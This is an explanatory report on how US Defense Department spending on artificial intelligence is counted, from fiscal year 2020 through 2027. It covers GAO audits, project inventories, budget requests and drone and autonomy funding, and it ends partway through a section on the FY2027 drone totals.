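# US Department of Defense Spending on Artificial Intelligence

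## How Pentagon money is tracked, and why there is no agreed total for AI

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, uses artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out objects in drone video, advise commanders, steer uncrewed vehicles, predict when equipment will need repair and run chatbots for office staff. It publishes no single, consistent total for what all this costs. The figures in circulation measure different things: the number of AI projects, the money the President asked Congress for, the budget for drones and other autonomous systems, or the value of contracts. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2027 the headline request grew from under $1 billion to tens of billions of dollars, largely because the categories changed, and much of the newest money depended on a bill that Congress had not passed. (A fiscal year, or FY, runs from 1 October to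 30 September and takes its name from the year in which it ends.)

Much of the public evidence on the lack of an agreed total comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Most of its report titles on the subject begin with "Artificial Intelligence", so dates are the best way to tell the reports apart.

### From request to payment

Suppose the Army wants money for software that recognizes vehicles in aerial images. The President asks Congress for it in the yearly budget request, and the Army describes the program in a justification document. Congress then takes up the request in two separate laws. The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy and authorizes spending levels but does not provide the money (Goss, *The FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*). That requires an appropriation, a law that makes a sum available for a stated purpose. Congress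 may appropriate more than the President requested, less, or nothing.

Once it has the appropriation, the Army can sign a contract or place an order. This legal commitment is called an obligation. When the contractor delivers and sends a bill, the Treasury pays it. The obligation can fall in a later fiscal year than the appropriation, and payment can come a year or more after the obligation, so the same dollar may appear in three different years' figures.

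Congress can also appropriate money through a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure outside the yearly appropriations acts. Defense money requested this way is called mandatory funding. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the 2025 reconciliation act appropriated about $1.7 billion for AI across the whole federal government, not just the Pentagon.

A contract ceiling, which is separate from this sequence, is the most the government could spend under a contract if it used every order and option. Ceilings exist because the department often signs before it knows how much it will need. Under an "indefinite delivery/indefinite quantity" contract, the two sides agree on terms and the department places orders later. Only those orders create obligations, apart from a guaranteed minimum. In July 2025 (FY2025) the department signed agreements with four leading AI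 companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The combined $800 million is not a measure of how much the department has ordered. These were "other transaction" agreements, which fall mostly outside the federal purchasing rules, and GAO warns that they risk less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts. The largest contract totals from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, are also ceilings.

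### The three accounts

Congress appropriates defense money into separate accounts, and three of them matter most for AI. *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO's February 2022 review of AI for weapon systems, describes what each generally pays for. Research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) covers scientific research and the development of new technology, such as training a model to recognize submarines. Procurement covers buying, building and modifying weapon systems and their parts. Operation and maintenance covers current operations, upkeep of equipment and civilian salaries.

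Operation and maintenance is the hardest of the three to search for AI. The department and other agencies often buy AI as a service, where the vendor licenses software and continuously updates it, and an office can pay for the subscription from the general funds that cover its other operating costs. Agencies also sometimes get AI without setting out to buy it, and it is not obvious how to count those contracts in a total of AI purchases. GAO describes a civilian agency that bought software for tracking building maintenance and received a chatbot with it because the vendor offered one as an extra.

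### Why AI is hard to isolate

AI is one component among many in most weapons, and the budget has a line for the whole weapon. The official who led the department's first AI inventory told GAO that AI is typically part of a larger program and that budget documents do not list its funding separately. Funding for a single AI system can also come from more than one program. Scarlet Dragon, an Army system for recognizing targets, got about 70 percent of its funding from Project Maven, the department's best-known effort to analyze drone video with machine learning, and the other 30 percent from a program called Tactical Radio Application Extension. A search of budget titles for "artificial intelligence" would not find either name.

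The department collects data on information technology spending, including AI. But its rules exempt organizations from reporting technology inside weapon systems because it is "not readily identifiable in the budget", according to GAO's department-wide audit *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2022). This exemption leaves out much of the AI that a reader would most expect a military total to include. Public figures also omit classified programs.

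Any total also depends on what counts as AI. The department's 2018 strategy defined it as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, which is broad enough to include older software that follows rules written by experts. GAO's weapons review used the term for machine learning, in which a program learns from data. Aircraft maintenance software that diagnoses faults from fixed rules therefore counts as AI only under the first definition. GAO surveyed 39 organizations across the department and found no consistent definition of AI and no consistent method for identifying, tracking or reporting AI work.

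In FY2021, for example, the department's central AI office was developing Smart Sensor, software that runs on drones, detects threats and sends video of them to analysts. An official told GAO that the office had committed roughly $50 million of its appropriations to Smart Sensor that year. That figure covers the AI capability but not the price of the aircraft.

In a hypothetical purchase, the department buys ten drones with $200 million of procurement money. It also spends $10 million of RDT&E money on target-recognition software, another $4 million of procurement money on onboard computers to run it, and $6 million of operation and maintenance money on cloud computing and people who label training images.

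| What the analyst counts | Total in the invented example |
|---|---|
| AI software alone | $10 million |
| Software, onboard computers, cloud and labeling | $20 million |
| Everything, including the aircraft | $220 million |

The largest total is 22 times the smallest, and all three are arithmetically correct. The first is suited to measuring the department's investment in AI technology, and the last to measuring its spending on weapons that use AI, though the aircraft would cost nearly as much without AI. A drone that only follows preset waypoints has some autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out tasks without continuous human control, but it may use no machine learning. The $1.8 billion requested for AI in FY2024 and the $13.4 billion requested for autonomy in FY2026 therefore do not form a trend.

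### The count of 685 projects

The department's first systematic attempt to list its AI programs dates from April 2021. Congress had requested the list the previous December, out of concern that the services were running many AI programs with little coordination. Congress gave the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the central AI office from 2018 to 2022, 120 days to produce it. Congress wanted each program's appropriation, project and line number, current and planned funding, and partners in industry and universities.

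The JAIC analyzed the unclassified budget documents for RDT&E and procurement, and it also drew on the AI investments that organizations already reported with their information technology budgets, which supplied 135 of the entries. It sorted what it found into "core AI", "AI enabled" and "AI enabling" work, but the department considers the exact definitions sensitive, along with the details of the search, and GAO left them out of its public report. The result was 685 projects and budget line items that included some AI activity. GAO broke them down by service and account:

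| Component | RDT&E | Procurement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 209 | 23 | 232 |
| Navy | 176 | 39 | 215 |
| Air Force, including Space Force | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Marine Corps | 26 | 7 | 33 |
| Other defense organizations | 117 | 8 | 125 |
| **All** | **602** | **83** | **685** |

Only 83 of the projects, about 12 percent, drew on procurement money. GAO took this as support for officials' description of most military AI as still in development. That is plausible, but the search also skewed the result toward projects in development, because the JAIC left out everything funded through operation and maintenance, including any tools already in daily use on those funds. It left out classified work too, in both cases because a computer could not yet read the justification documents. The JAIC also omitted its own operating budget; GAO puts the center's whole budget for FY2021 at $278.2 million.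 Officials expected to find more projects in operation and maintenance but could not estimate how many, so every number in the table is a minimum, including the 685 projects overall and the 33 in the Marine Corps.

The list was also hard to connect to weapons. GAO compared the project titles with the department's 88 major weapon systems and found a clear match for 17, including the MQ-9 drone. Most of the 685 projects had no tie to a particular system, often because the same software could serve several.

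The project count does not provide a dollar total. Congress had asked for funding data, but the JAIC could not supply any because AI had no separate line in the budget documents. A count gives a small laboratory study the same weight as the $50 million Smart Sensor. The Army has 232 projects and the Air Force 80, which may mean that the Army spends more, that its projects are smaller, or that it splits work into more budget lines. Nobody has established an average cost per project, so the total cannot be calculated from the 685 projects.

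The department requested $874 million for AI in FY2022. A JAIC official told GAO that this figure covered the center's operating budget and some other investments, but not all of the department's AI spending.

### GAO's audit of the inventory

The JAIC told Congress that the first list was incomplete. It planned a second phase, with a database tool that would add operation and maintenance, classified work and funding, and it aimed to meet Congress's remaining requirements by August 2022. GAO's March 2022 audit found this plan inadequate. The schedule gave delivery dates but not how long each task would take, and it stopped at December 2021, although the JAIC expected to keep refining the tool for two or three years. The audit also examined nine of the department's AI strategies and related plans. None fully described the resources and investments they required, and four did not address them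 at all.

GAO made seven recommendations, and the department agreed to all of them. GAO asked for a proper roadmap for the inventory and its budget data, common terminology, performance indicators, more complete strategies with regular reviews, a plan for a shared AI development platform, and written guidance on which organizations are responsible for what. GAO's web page for the audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), now lists six of the recommendations as closed and implemented. The one on roles and responsibilities remains open because the department had not issued the directive meant to define them as of August 2025, when it reorganized the office concerned.

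GAO had asked for a roadmap, and the department produced one after the White House budget office requested a plan for capturing AI investments. GAO closed the inventory recommendation after accepting that the roadmap listed requirements, milestones and completion dates. The closure shows that the department has a plan for counting its AI spending, but not that it has finished the count.

### Newer counts, and the office behind them

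Civilian agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI "use cases", the specific situations in which they use the technology. The 11 agencies in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported 571 in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. The 2022 law that made these inventories a statutory requirement exempts the Department of Defense, but the department keeps some lists of its own. For its 2026 study of acquisitions, GAO reviewed a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities. The newest count, given by officials in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* of October 2026, is 378 use cases across the department as of February 2026.

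The figures of 685 projects and 378 use cases count different things, so they do not show that military AI shrank. The 685 projects are entries in budget documents, including research that may never reach a user. The 378 use cases are situations in which someone employs AI. A single use case may draw on several budget lines, and a single line may support many use cases. The newer figure is no better than the older one for estimating spending.

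The department has similar trouble counting its AI workers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions required AI skills. It had defined AI work roles but had not assigned anyone to enter them in its personnel systems. Salaries are part of the cost of AI, and nobody can total them until personnel records identify the AI workforce. All three of GAO's recommendations remain open, though one has been partly addressed. The department planned to code the roles by September 2026 and finish defining the workforce by March 2027.

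Much of this work falls to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which replaced the JAIC in 2022. In August 2025 the department had the office report to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering instead of directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. GAO's October 2026 report covers the CDAO's oversight of "Responsible AI", the department's program for safe and trustworthy systems, rather than its bookkeeping, but it found that the office had filled only three of its ten authorized Responsible AI positions as of February 2026 (also reported in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news account of the GAO report, the council that coordinates the program did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter, and 29 of the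 program's 64 planned lines of effort were incomplete as of April 2026. GAO recommended a charter and action on staffing, and the department agreed to both, though CDAO officials had told GAO that the office was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it restructured. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out the earlier recommendations on collaboration and the workforce.

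## Budget requests for artificial intelligence, fiscal years 2020 to 2027

The department has included a headline figure for AI in most of its recent budget requests, so requests are the easiest measure to follow over time. However, the programs covered by that figure have changed several times.

### The stated request, year by year

The figures for the early years come from the department's budget overviews and the AI Index, an annual statistical report by Stanford University. The table gives the nearest headline figure for FY2026 and FY2027 because the department changed its categories.

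| Fiscal year | Requested | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $927 million | AI and machine learning, chiefly the JAIC and Project Maven |
| 2021 | $841 million | AI, chiefly the JAIC and Project Maven |
| 2022 | $874 million | The JAIC's operating budget and some other AI investments |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | AI-specific research, as the AI Index records it |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI |
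| 2025 | $1.8 billion | AI and machine learning, workforce development, and department-wide data management |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomy, including uncrewed vehicles |
| 2027 | $58.5 billion | AI together with joint command and control |

The first three figures are similar and mostly cover one central office and one large project. They leave out much of the work in the military services, which accounted for 560 of the 685 projects in the 2021 inventory.

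Some sources say the department gave no AI total in its FY2023 request, but the 2023 edition of the AI Index reports $1.1 billion and attributes the figure to the department's comptroller, its chief budget officer. The table uses that figure because a specific number with a named source is better evidence than a failure to find one. It is still the table's least certain entry, and the AI Index describes it as research money, which may be a narrower category than those used for FY2022 and FY2024.

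The request then rose to $1.8 billion in FY2024 and stayed there in FY2025. Officials blamed the flat request on the Fiscal Responsibility Act, according to DefenseScoop's *Why the Pentagon didn’t request higher funding for AI in fiscal 2025*. This June 2023 law suspended the limit on federal borrowing in exchange for caps on discretionary spending, which Congress provides through yearly appropriations acts. Breaking the caps would have triggered automatic cuts. The FY2025 request was the first that the department prepared under the caps. A spokesperson said the department had prioritized readiness and personnel and had trimmed programs that would not deliver anything until the 2030s.

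The caps made money tight, but they applied to defense spending as a whole, so the department could have raised its AI request by cutting something else. When DefenseScoop asked, officials could not immediately list the programs inside the $1.8 billion, so it is unclear whether the FY2024 and FY2025 figures cover the same work. Congress never passed a regular defense appropriation for FY2025. The military spent the entire year under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly holds spending at existing levels, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

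The definition of the headline figure changes twice after FY2025. The FY2026 figure measures autonomy, and the FY2027 figure of $58.5 billion combines AI with joint command and control, the networks and software that connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. The FY2024 request listed AI and joint command and control separately, at $1.8 billion and $1.4 billion. Their sum of $3.2 billion is a fairer baseline for the FY2027 figure than the AI request alone, though the boundaries of the command-and-control category may also have changed. Even on this basis, the request grew about 18-fold in three years, and most of the growth came from a single new program.

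### The central AI office and DARPA

The budget of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the department's central AI office, is narrower than the department's overall AI request but easier to define. It was $242 million in FY2020, according to White House figures. The request for FY2021 was $290 million, slightly more than the $278.2 million budget that GAO later reported.

The department formed the CDAO in 2022 by combining the JAIC, the office of the chief data officer, a data analytics platform called Advana, and the Defense Digital Service, a team of software engineers. In 2023 the department divided Project Maven, sending most of it to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and some to the CDAO.

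These moves make the most striking increase in the office's budget hard to interpret. One CDAO prototyping line went from $278 million enacted in FY2023 to $615 million requested for FY2024, a rise of 121 percent. This compares an appropriation with a request, and a line also grows when the department moves an existing program into it, even though total spending on AI stays the same. The totals don't show how much of the $337 million increase was new AI work and how much was transferred from other lines. To separate the two, an analyst would have to find out which line paid for each project the year before and subtract the transfers.

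The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research, has separate budget lines. In September 2018 it announced AI Next, a multiyear campaign worth more than $2 billion. That sum covered existing programs as well as new ones, so not all of it was new spending. The White House requested $459 million for DARPA's AI research in FY2021, $50 million more than in FY2020. The $459 million is roughly what a five-year, $2 billion campaign would need each year.

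DARPA's later AI spending is harder to isolate because the technology spread through its portfolio. Matt Turek, deputy director of the agency's Information Innovation Office, said in 2024 that about 70 percent of DARPA's programs used AI, machine learning or autonomy in some form. A total that included every program using AI could cover most of the agency, which has a budget of roughly $4 billion a year, while a total limited to programs about AI itself would omit many of them.

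### Inside the FY2027 request

The $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control includes $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. The other $12.5 billion supports systems such as the Joint Fires Network and the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven.

The infrastructure program mainly covers computing power. Offices across the department now buy separate clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most modern AI, as needed. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) calls this arrangement inefficient and financially unsustainable. The department wants shared infrastructure instead: regional computing centers in the United States and abroad, a core facility for training models, computing located alongside the regional military commands, and container-sized units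 for use in the field.

The overview calls for government-owned infrastructure but also for investment in some facilities that contractors would own and operate. The word "sovereign" suggests that the government would own all of this, and Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* interprets it that way.

All $46 billion is mandatory funding, and so are two smaller AI items. The department requested $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", whose details are classified, and $500 million for "pace-setting projects", which are meant to show how quickly the department can adopt AI in cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance. The detailed list attached to the overview shows where the money would go:

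| Item in the FY2027 mandatory request | Account | Requested |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure, Office of the Secretary of Defense | Procurement | $29.5 billion |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure, Defense Information Systems Agency | Operation and maintenance | $12.3 billion |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure, Defense Information Systems Agency | Procurement | $4.2 billion |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | RDT&E | $2.4 billion |
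| Pace-setting projects | RDT&E | $0.5 billion |
| **Total** | | **$48.9 billion** |

The list also shows why some reports give $4.2 billion as the cost of the whole infrastructure program, although that is only 9 percent of the request. Defence Blog took the figure from the department's procurement document, where it is the only amount listed under the program's name. The $29.5 billion is in the same account but in a general line called "Major Equipment, OSD", which also holds $1 billion for an unrelated investment fund. The remaining $12.3 billion is not in the procurement document because it is operating money for the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks.

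The $46 billion is not a yearly rate of spending. MeriTalk describes a multi-year effort, and the program had no funding under its own procurement line in FY2025 or FY2026. If Congress provided the full amount, the department would probably obligate it over several years. A chart that put all of it in FY2027 would show a large jump that year and then an apparent steep drop.

The $48.9 billion also leaves out AI in other parts of the request. The $1 billion investment fund, for instance, could buy stakes in companies that make AI hardware, or in critical minerals, energy or shipping companies. The separate $53.6 billion request for drones includes software that lets uncrewed systems work together.

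### The 2021 commission's targets

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that Congress created in 2018, published its final report in March 2021. It recommended that the department spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research and development by 2025. (Its $32 billion target was for research outside defense.)

The department's stated AI request for FY2025 was $1.8 billion, less than a quarter of the recommended level. The comparison is rough because the $1.8 billion included workforce training and data management, which are not research, and may have missed AI research inside weapon programs. The shortfall is large enough that the department probably missed the target under any narrow definition of AI research, but it could have met the target if every research program that uses some AI were counted.

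The $46 billion for infrastructure in the FY2027 request is nearly six times the commission's target, but it does not count toward that target because none of it is RDT&E money. Of the $46 billion, $33.7 billion is procurement and $12.3 billion is operation and maintenance. The two AI items in the mandatory request that do come from RDT&E total $2.9 billion. This is the part of the new AI money that best matches what the commission had in mind, though the regular budget also funds AI research. Computing centers would help researchers, and one could reasonably argue that the target is out of date and should be replaced now that AI research depends so heavily on computing power.

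The commission also wanted the department to devote at least 3.4 percent of its budget to science and technology, the early-stage part of research and development. This target is easier to check because the category is well established. MeriTalk puts the FY2027 science and technology request at $25.7 billion. That is 1.8 percent of the department's total request of $1.45 trillion, or 2.3 percent of the $1.1 trillion discretionary part, both well below the target.

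### What Congress has done

Congress had provided none of the $46 billion by the start of December 2026. The money was part of a $350 billion mandatory request intended for reconciliation, which lets a majority party pass a bill in the Senate without the 60 votes that most legislation needs. Both chambers must first adopt a budget resolution that instructs committees to write the bill.

The House took that first step on 22 July, when it voted 216 to 214 to adopt a resolution for a $95 billion package, mostly for the war with Iran (Roll Call, *GOP budget blueprint adopted in House as Senate resists*, 2026). Only $60 billion of the package was for defense, about $290 billion less than the President wanted (Mesa, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*, 2026). In August, Senate Republicans put off their own resolution until the fall (Roll Call, *Republicans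 punt budget for reconciliation package into the fall*, 2026), and the Senate did not vote on one before the November midterm elections.

Democrats won those elections and will take control of Congress in January 2027. On 12 November, President Trump urged Senate Republicans to move the full $350 billion immediately. Santaliz (2026), in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*, reported that a week later House Republicans were calling the package dead on arrival unless it came with spending cuts. Jodey Arrington, the Republican chair of the House Budget Committee, did not believe it had the votes. The House had 16 days left in session. Senate leaders still called reconciliation an option but had not committed to it. The majority leader, John Thune, also wanted to explore a deal with Democrats. Passage before January looked unlikely.

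The regular FY2027 appropriations could in principle have saved some of the AI money. House appropriators released a defense bill of about $1 trillion in June (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). Later that month they added language requiring scrutiny of proposed data centers on military bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*), which could affect where the department puts its computing centers.

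The Senate Appropriations Committee's version, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), appeared only in mid-November and was still a draft for the committee's use. It would move nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as mandatory funding into regular appropriations. The committee Republicans' summary of the bill, *Defense, 2027*, lists $40.6 billion for new multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense program and $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter. If all of these amounts are among the transfers, as the summary suggests, about $13 billion of the transferred money is left for everything else, so the draft could fund at most a fraction of the AI infrastructure request.

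The committee objects to one-time money in general. In its explanatory statement, it argues that companies will not invest in new production without steady yearly funding, and that a continuing resolution does not extend programs funded through reconciliation. The committee also says the department had obligated only 50 percent of the money from the 2025 reconciliation act almost a year after Congress passed it. The argument for steady funding is strongest for munitions, because factories need repeat orders. A computing center is closer to a one-time purchase, but its chips age quickly and its electricity and staff cost money every year. The $12.3 billion operating portion of the infrastructure request would be hard to treat as a one-time expense.

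Neither chamber had finished its work on the 12 regular spending bills by 30 November (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The government was running on a stopgap funding bill that the House had passed on 1 September (ABC News, 2026, *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections*) and that was due to expire on 11 December. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap lasting until February or March.

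A further stopgap would be a problem for any new AI program because it would exclude money for new programs unless Congress wrote in an exception (Rosenberg, 2026, *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*). In late November the White House asked for exceptions for 22 Pentagon programs and said that more requests would follow. Rosenberg highlights missile defense, missiles, counter-drone systems, submarines and a new battleship.

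### The argument that operating money is short

In *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, an article for the defense website War on the Rocks, Adam Lackey (2026) argues that the Pentagon can request large sums for AI infrastructure and still have too little money for AI software. His company, Onebrief, sells AI-enabled planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges that it has a commercial interest in the funding he calls for.

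Lackey's argument starts with how commands buy software. Congress has given the department a dedicated software appropriation, but only as a limited pilot, so most commands pay for software tools from operation and maintenance, the account that also pays for training, repairs and flight hours. The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, used up much of that money, and the Navy's top officer said the service was already cutting exercises, flight hours and recruit instruction. In June the President ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Later that month the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funding, including $67.1 billion for defense, but the request had no dedicated line for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", without details. Lackey wants Congress to add an explicit line for AI software.

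The claim that operating accounts are under pressure is well supported, because it rests on statements by military leaders with no stake in his company. The effect on AI software is less certain. A command that is short of money might cancel a software subscription, or keep it and cancel an exercise, and evidence about the account as a whole cannot show which happened. A protected budget line would also help vendors whether or not their products were the best use of scarce money. However, it would make AI spending easier to measure, because software purchases now hidden in general operating funds would be listed separately.

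The $12.3 billion in operating money in the FY2027 infrastructure request would go to the Defense Information Systems Agency for shared infrastructure. The commands would still have to find money for their own software, so the request would not by itself solve the problem Lackey describes.

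## Drones and autonomy, and how much of that money is for AI

Much of the money that news reports describe as military AI spending is for drones and other autonomous systems. Spending on autonomy overlaps only partly with spending on AI, because some drones use no AI and much AI is used for purposes other than controlling vehicles. An analyst needs to know the size of that overlap to estimate how much of an autonomy budget is for AI.

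### The overlap in research budgets

In *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) tried to measure AI's share of this spending for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They counted only the basic, applied and advanced research in the FY2020 research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) justification books of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and DARPA, so their totals leave out later development, purchases and operating costs.

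The books divide the budget into large program elements, then projects, then smaller pieces the CSET team calls components. The team searched the descriptions at each level for keywords from two lists. The autonomy list includes "unmanned", "robot" and "swarm", and the AI list includes "machine learning", "neural network" and "computer vision". A description could match both lists.

Of 2,312 components, 789 matched the autonomy list, 287 matched the AI list and 198 matched both. Those 198 made up 69 percent of the AI components but only 25 percent of the autonomy components. They account for about $4.0 billion over three years, which is 68 percent of the AI money and 26 percent of the autonomy money. This estimate combines the team's percentages for each service with its component costs.

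Some of this overlap comes from the keyword lists. "Autonomous vehicle" is on the AI list and "autonomous" is on the autonomy list, so any component that mentions an autonomous vehicle counts as both AI and autonomy. The autonomy list also includes "algorithm", a word likely to appear in descriptions of AI research that has nothing to do with vehicles. The 69 percent figure is therefore probably too high.

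The dollar totals depend heavily on the method. Adding up the team's figures for the services and DARPA gives these totals for FY2018 to FY2020, the last year being a request:

| Method | Autonomy | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Matching components | $15.5 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Matching program elements | $14.3 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Maximum: matching program elements, plus matching projects and components elsewhere | $23.4 billion | $11.6 billion |

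The two AI totals of $5.9 billion agree only by chance. For advanced research, the component method gives $1.3 billion and the program element method gives $0.2 billion. For basic research, the program element method gives far more. The component method misses projects that do not list costs for their parts. The program element method counts everything in a matching program, whether or not it involves AI. The Air Force's University Research Initiatives, for example, had an estimated cost of $1.15 billion for FY2018 to FY2024. That method counts it as AI because its description lists AI among many topics, including nanotechnology and sensor networks, but none of its six components mentions AI.

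Even the lower AI estimate works out to about $2 billion a year, roughly twice the department's FY2020 AI request. But that request left out much of the military services' work, and some of the matching components probably involve only a little AI.

Konaev and colleagues also found research on uncrewed vehicles, information processing, decision support and targeting. They concluded that AI research unrelated to autonomy got a relatively small share, which they considered a possible gap, for instance in cyber defense. Many programs aimed to have people and machines work in teams, but the word "trust" appeared in only 11 of the 287 AI components.

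The team said it was moderately confident in its estimates and advised readers to treat them as a sign of priorities, not purely as financial figures. The descriptions contain little technical detail, and each service writes them differently. Program managers may also have added AI terms to descriptions of work that involves little AI, because the subject was popular.

### From Replicator to the DAWG

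Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced the Replicator initiative in August 2023. It aimed to field thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). The systems were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing some. In September 2024 the department added a second effort, to buy defenses against small drones.

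*Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) described Replicator's funding as still uncertain three months after the program was announced. The department later planned about $500 million a year for it in FY2024 and FY2025, and got part of the FY2024 money by asking Congress for permission to shift funds from other programs.

Press reports put the number of systems delivered by the deadline in the hundreds, well short of the goal. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the department has been secretive about Replicator from the start, which makes the details hard to check. Some members of Congress said they had trouble getting information about it. Without public delivery numbers and prices, outsiders cannot work out what each drone cost or how much of that was for AI.

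In 2025 the department set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) as Replicator's successor. The group works with companies to test their drones and the software that coordinates them. It received $225.9 million for FY2026, less than half of what the department had planned for Replicator in each of the two previous years.

### The $13.4 billion request for FY2026

At the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*, a reporter asked for the total AI request and how it compared with FY2025. A senior official answered with a different category, $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems", and broke it down as follows. (The transcript gives the underwater figure as "$7.34 million", an apparent error for $734 million.)

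| Category | Requested, FY2026 | Share of $13.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Aerial drones | $9.4 billion | 70% |
| Surface vessels | $1.7 billion | 13% |
| Software and other enabling capabilities | $1.2 billion | 9% |
| Underwater systems | $734 million | 5% |
| Ground vehicles | $210 million | 2% |

The items add up to about $13.2 billion, and rounding could explain the difference from the total. The department labels the total "autonomous and remotely operated systems", so it includes vehicles that a person steers from a distance.

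None of the five categories is labelled as AI, so the share of the $13.4 billion explicitly labelled as AI alone is zero. Some news reports nevertheless described the whole sum as AI spending, including CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). That article also mentions $200 million for "AI and automation technologies", but this money is not part of the $13.4 billion. At the briefing, the official listed it under a separate $1.8 billion for audits, to speed up checks of the department's financial statements.

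The category closest to AI is the $1.2 billion for software and other enabling capabilities, which help the vehicles work together. It probably includes some software that is not AI, and it may leave out AI that comes installed in a drone. Applying the 26 percent overlap from the CSET data to the full $13.4 billion gives about $3.5 billion. That ratio comes from research budgets, and the share is probably lower when the department buys finished aircraft, although AI has become more common in drones since 2020. Both figures are rough estimates of AI spending, but they suggest that most of the $13.4 billion is not for AI.

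A better estimate would require going through the budget program by program. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) reports that 62 procurement documents alone use the terms "autonomy", "autonomous" or "remotely operated".

The department was already paying for drones in FY2025 but did not count them in its $1.8 billion AI request, so the $13.4 billion does not represent a sevenfold increase in spending in one year. A Navy official said at the briefing that the Navy's FY2026 autonomy request was $5.3 billion, $2.2 billion more than in FY2025. The Navy alone therefore had about $3.1 billion for autonomy in FY2025, more than the whole department's AI request that year, and its increase was about 71 percent. The FY2021 request also listed the two separately, with $1.7 billion for autonomy and about $800 million for AI.

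The FY2026 figures also do not show whether AI funding rose or fell. The Department of Defense comptroller's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) mentions "crucial" investments in AI but gives no total for them. It describes AI as "an overlaying capability that will pervade every system".

### The $53.6 billion Drone Dominance request for FY2027

The department's largest drone request is for Drone Dominance, a multi-year program that depends entirely on the reconciliation money Congress had not approved. The Department of War divides the request into five parts:

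| Part of the FY2027 request | Requested | Share | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | $16.85 billion | 31.4% | Uncrewed systems for air, land and sea |
| Counter-drone defenses | $14.4 billion | 26.9% | Fixed and mobile defenses and interceptors, protecting more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | $13.53 billion | 25.2% | Leased sites, container platforms and commercial transport |
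| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | 8.4% | Software, controls and testing that let systems work together |
| Force generation | $4.32 billion | 8.1% | Personnel, exercises and upkeep |
| **Total** | **$53.6 billion** | **100%** | |

Collaborative autonomy is the part closest to AI. It includes "intent-based tasking", in which an operator sets a goal and the machines work out how to reach it. Its 8.4 percent share is close to the 9 percent for software and enabling capabilities in FY2026, and it has the same weaknesses as an estimate of AI spending. It counts interfaces and testing that may involve no AI, and it leaves out any AI on board drones and interceptors bought under other parts of the program.

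Some AI for drones could also be funded through a separate request, the $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control. That request includes $6.8 billion to build AI into platforms, other systems and office work, according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). The overview does not list drones separately within the $6.8 billion.

The name "Drone Dominance" is also used in two ways. DroneXL (2026) uses it for a campaign to buy 200,000 small, cheap drones by 2027, separate from the DAWG's work on larger, longer-range attack drones. The budget request uses it for the full $53.6 billion, including logistics and counter-drone defenses.

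### The $54.6 billion and $74 billion totals

News coverage of the FY2027 request also used two larger figures. One is $54.6 billion, the full request for the DAWG, which DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reported from the department's RDT&E budget. That is $1.0 billion more than the $53.6 billion Drone Dominance request, which covers only mandatory funding, so the difference is probably money for the group in the regular budget.

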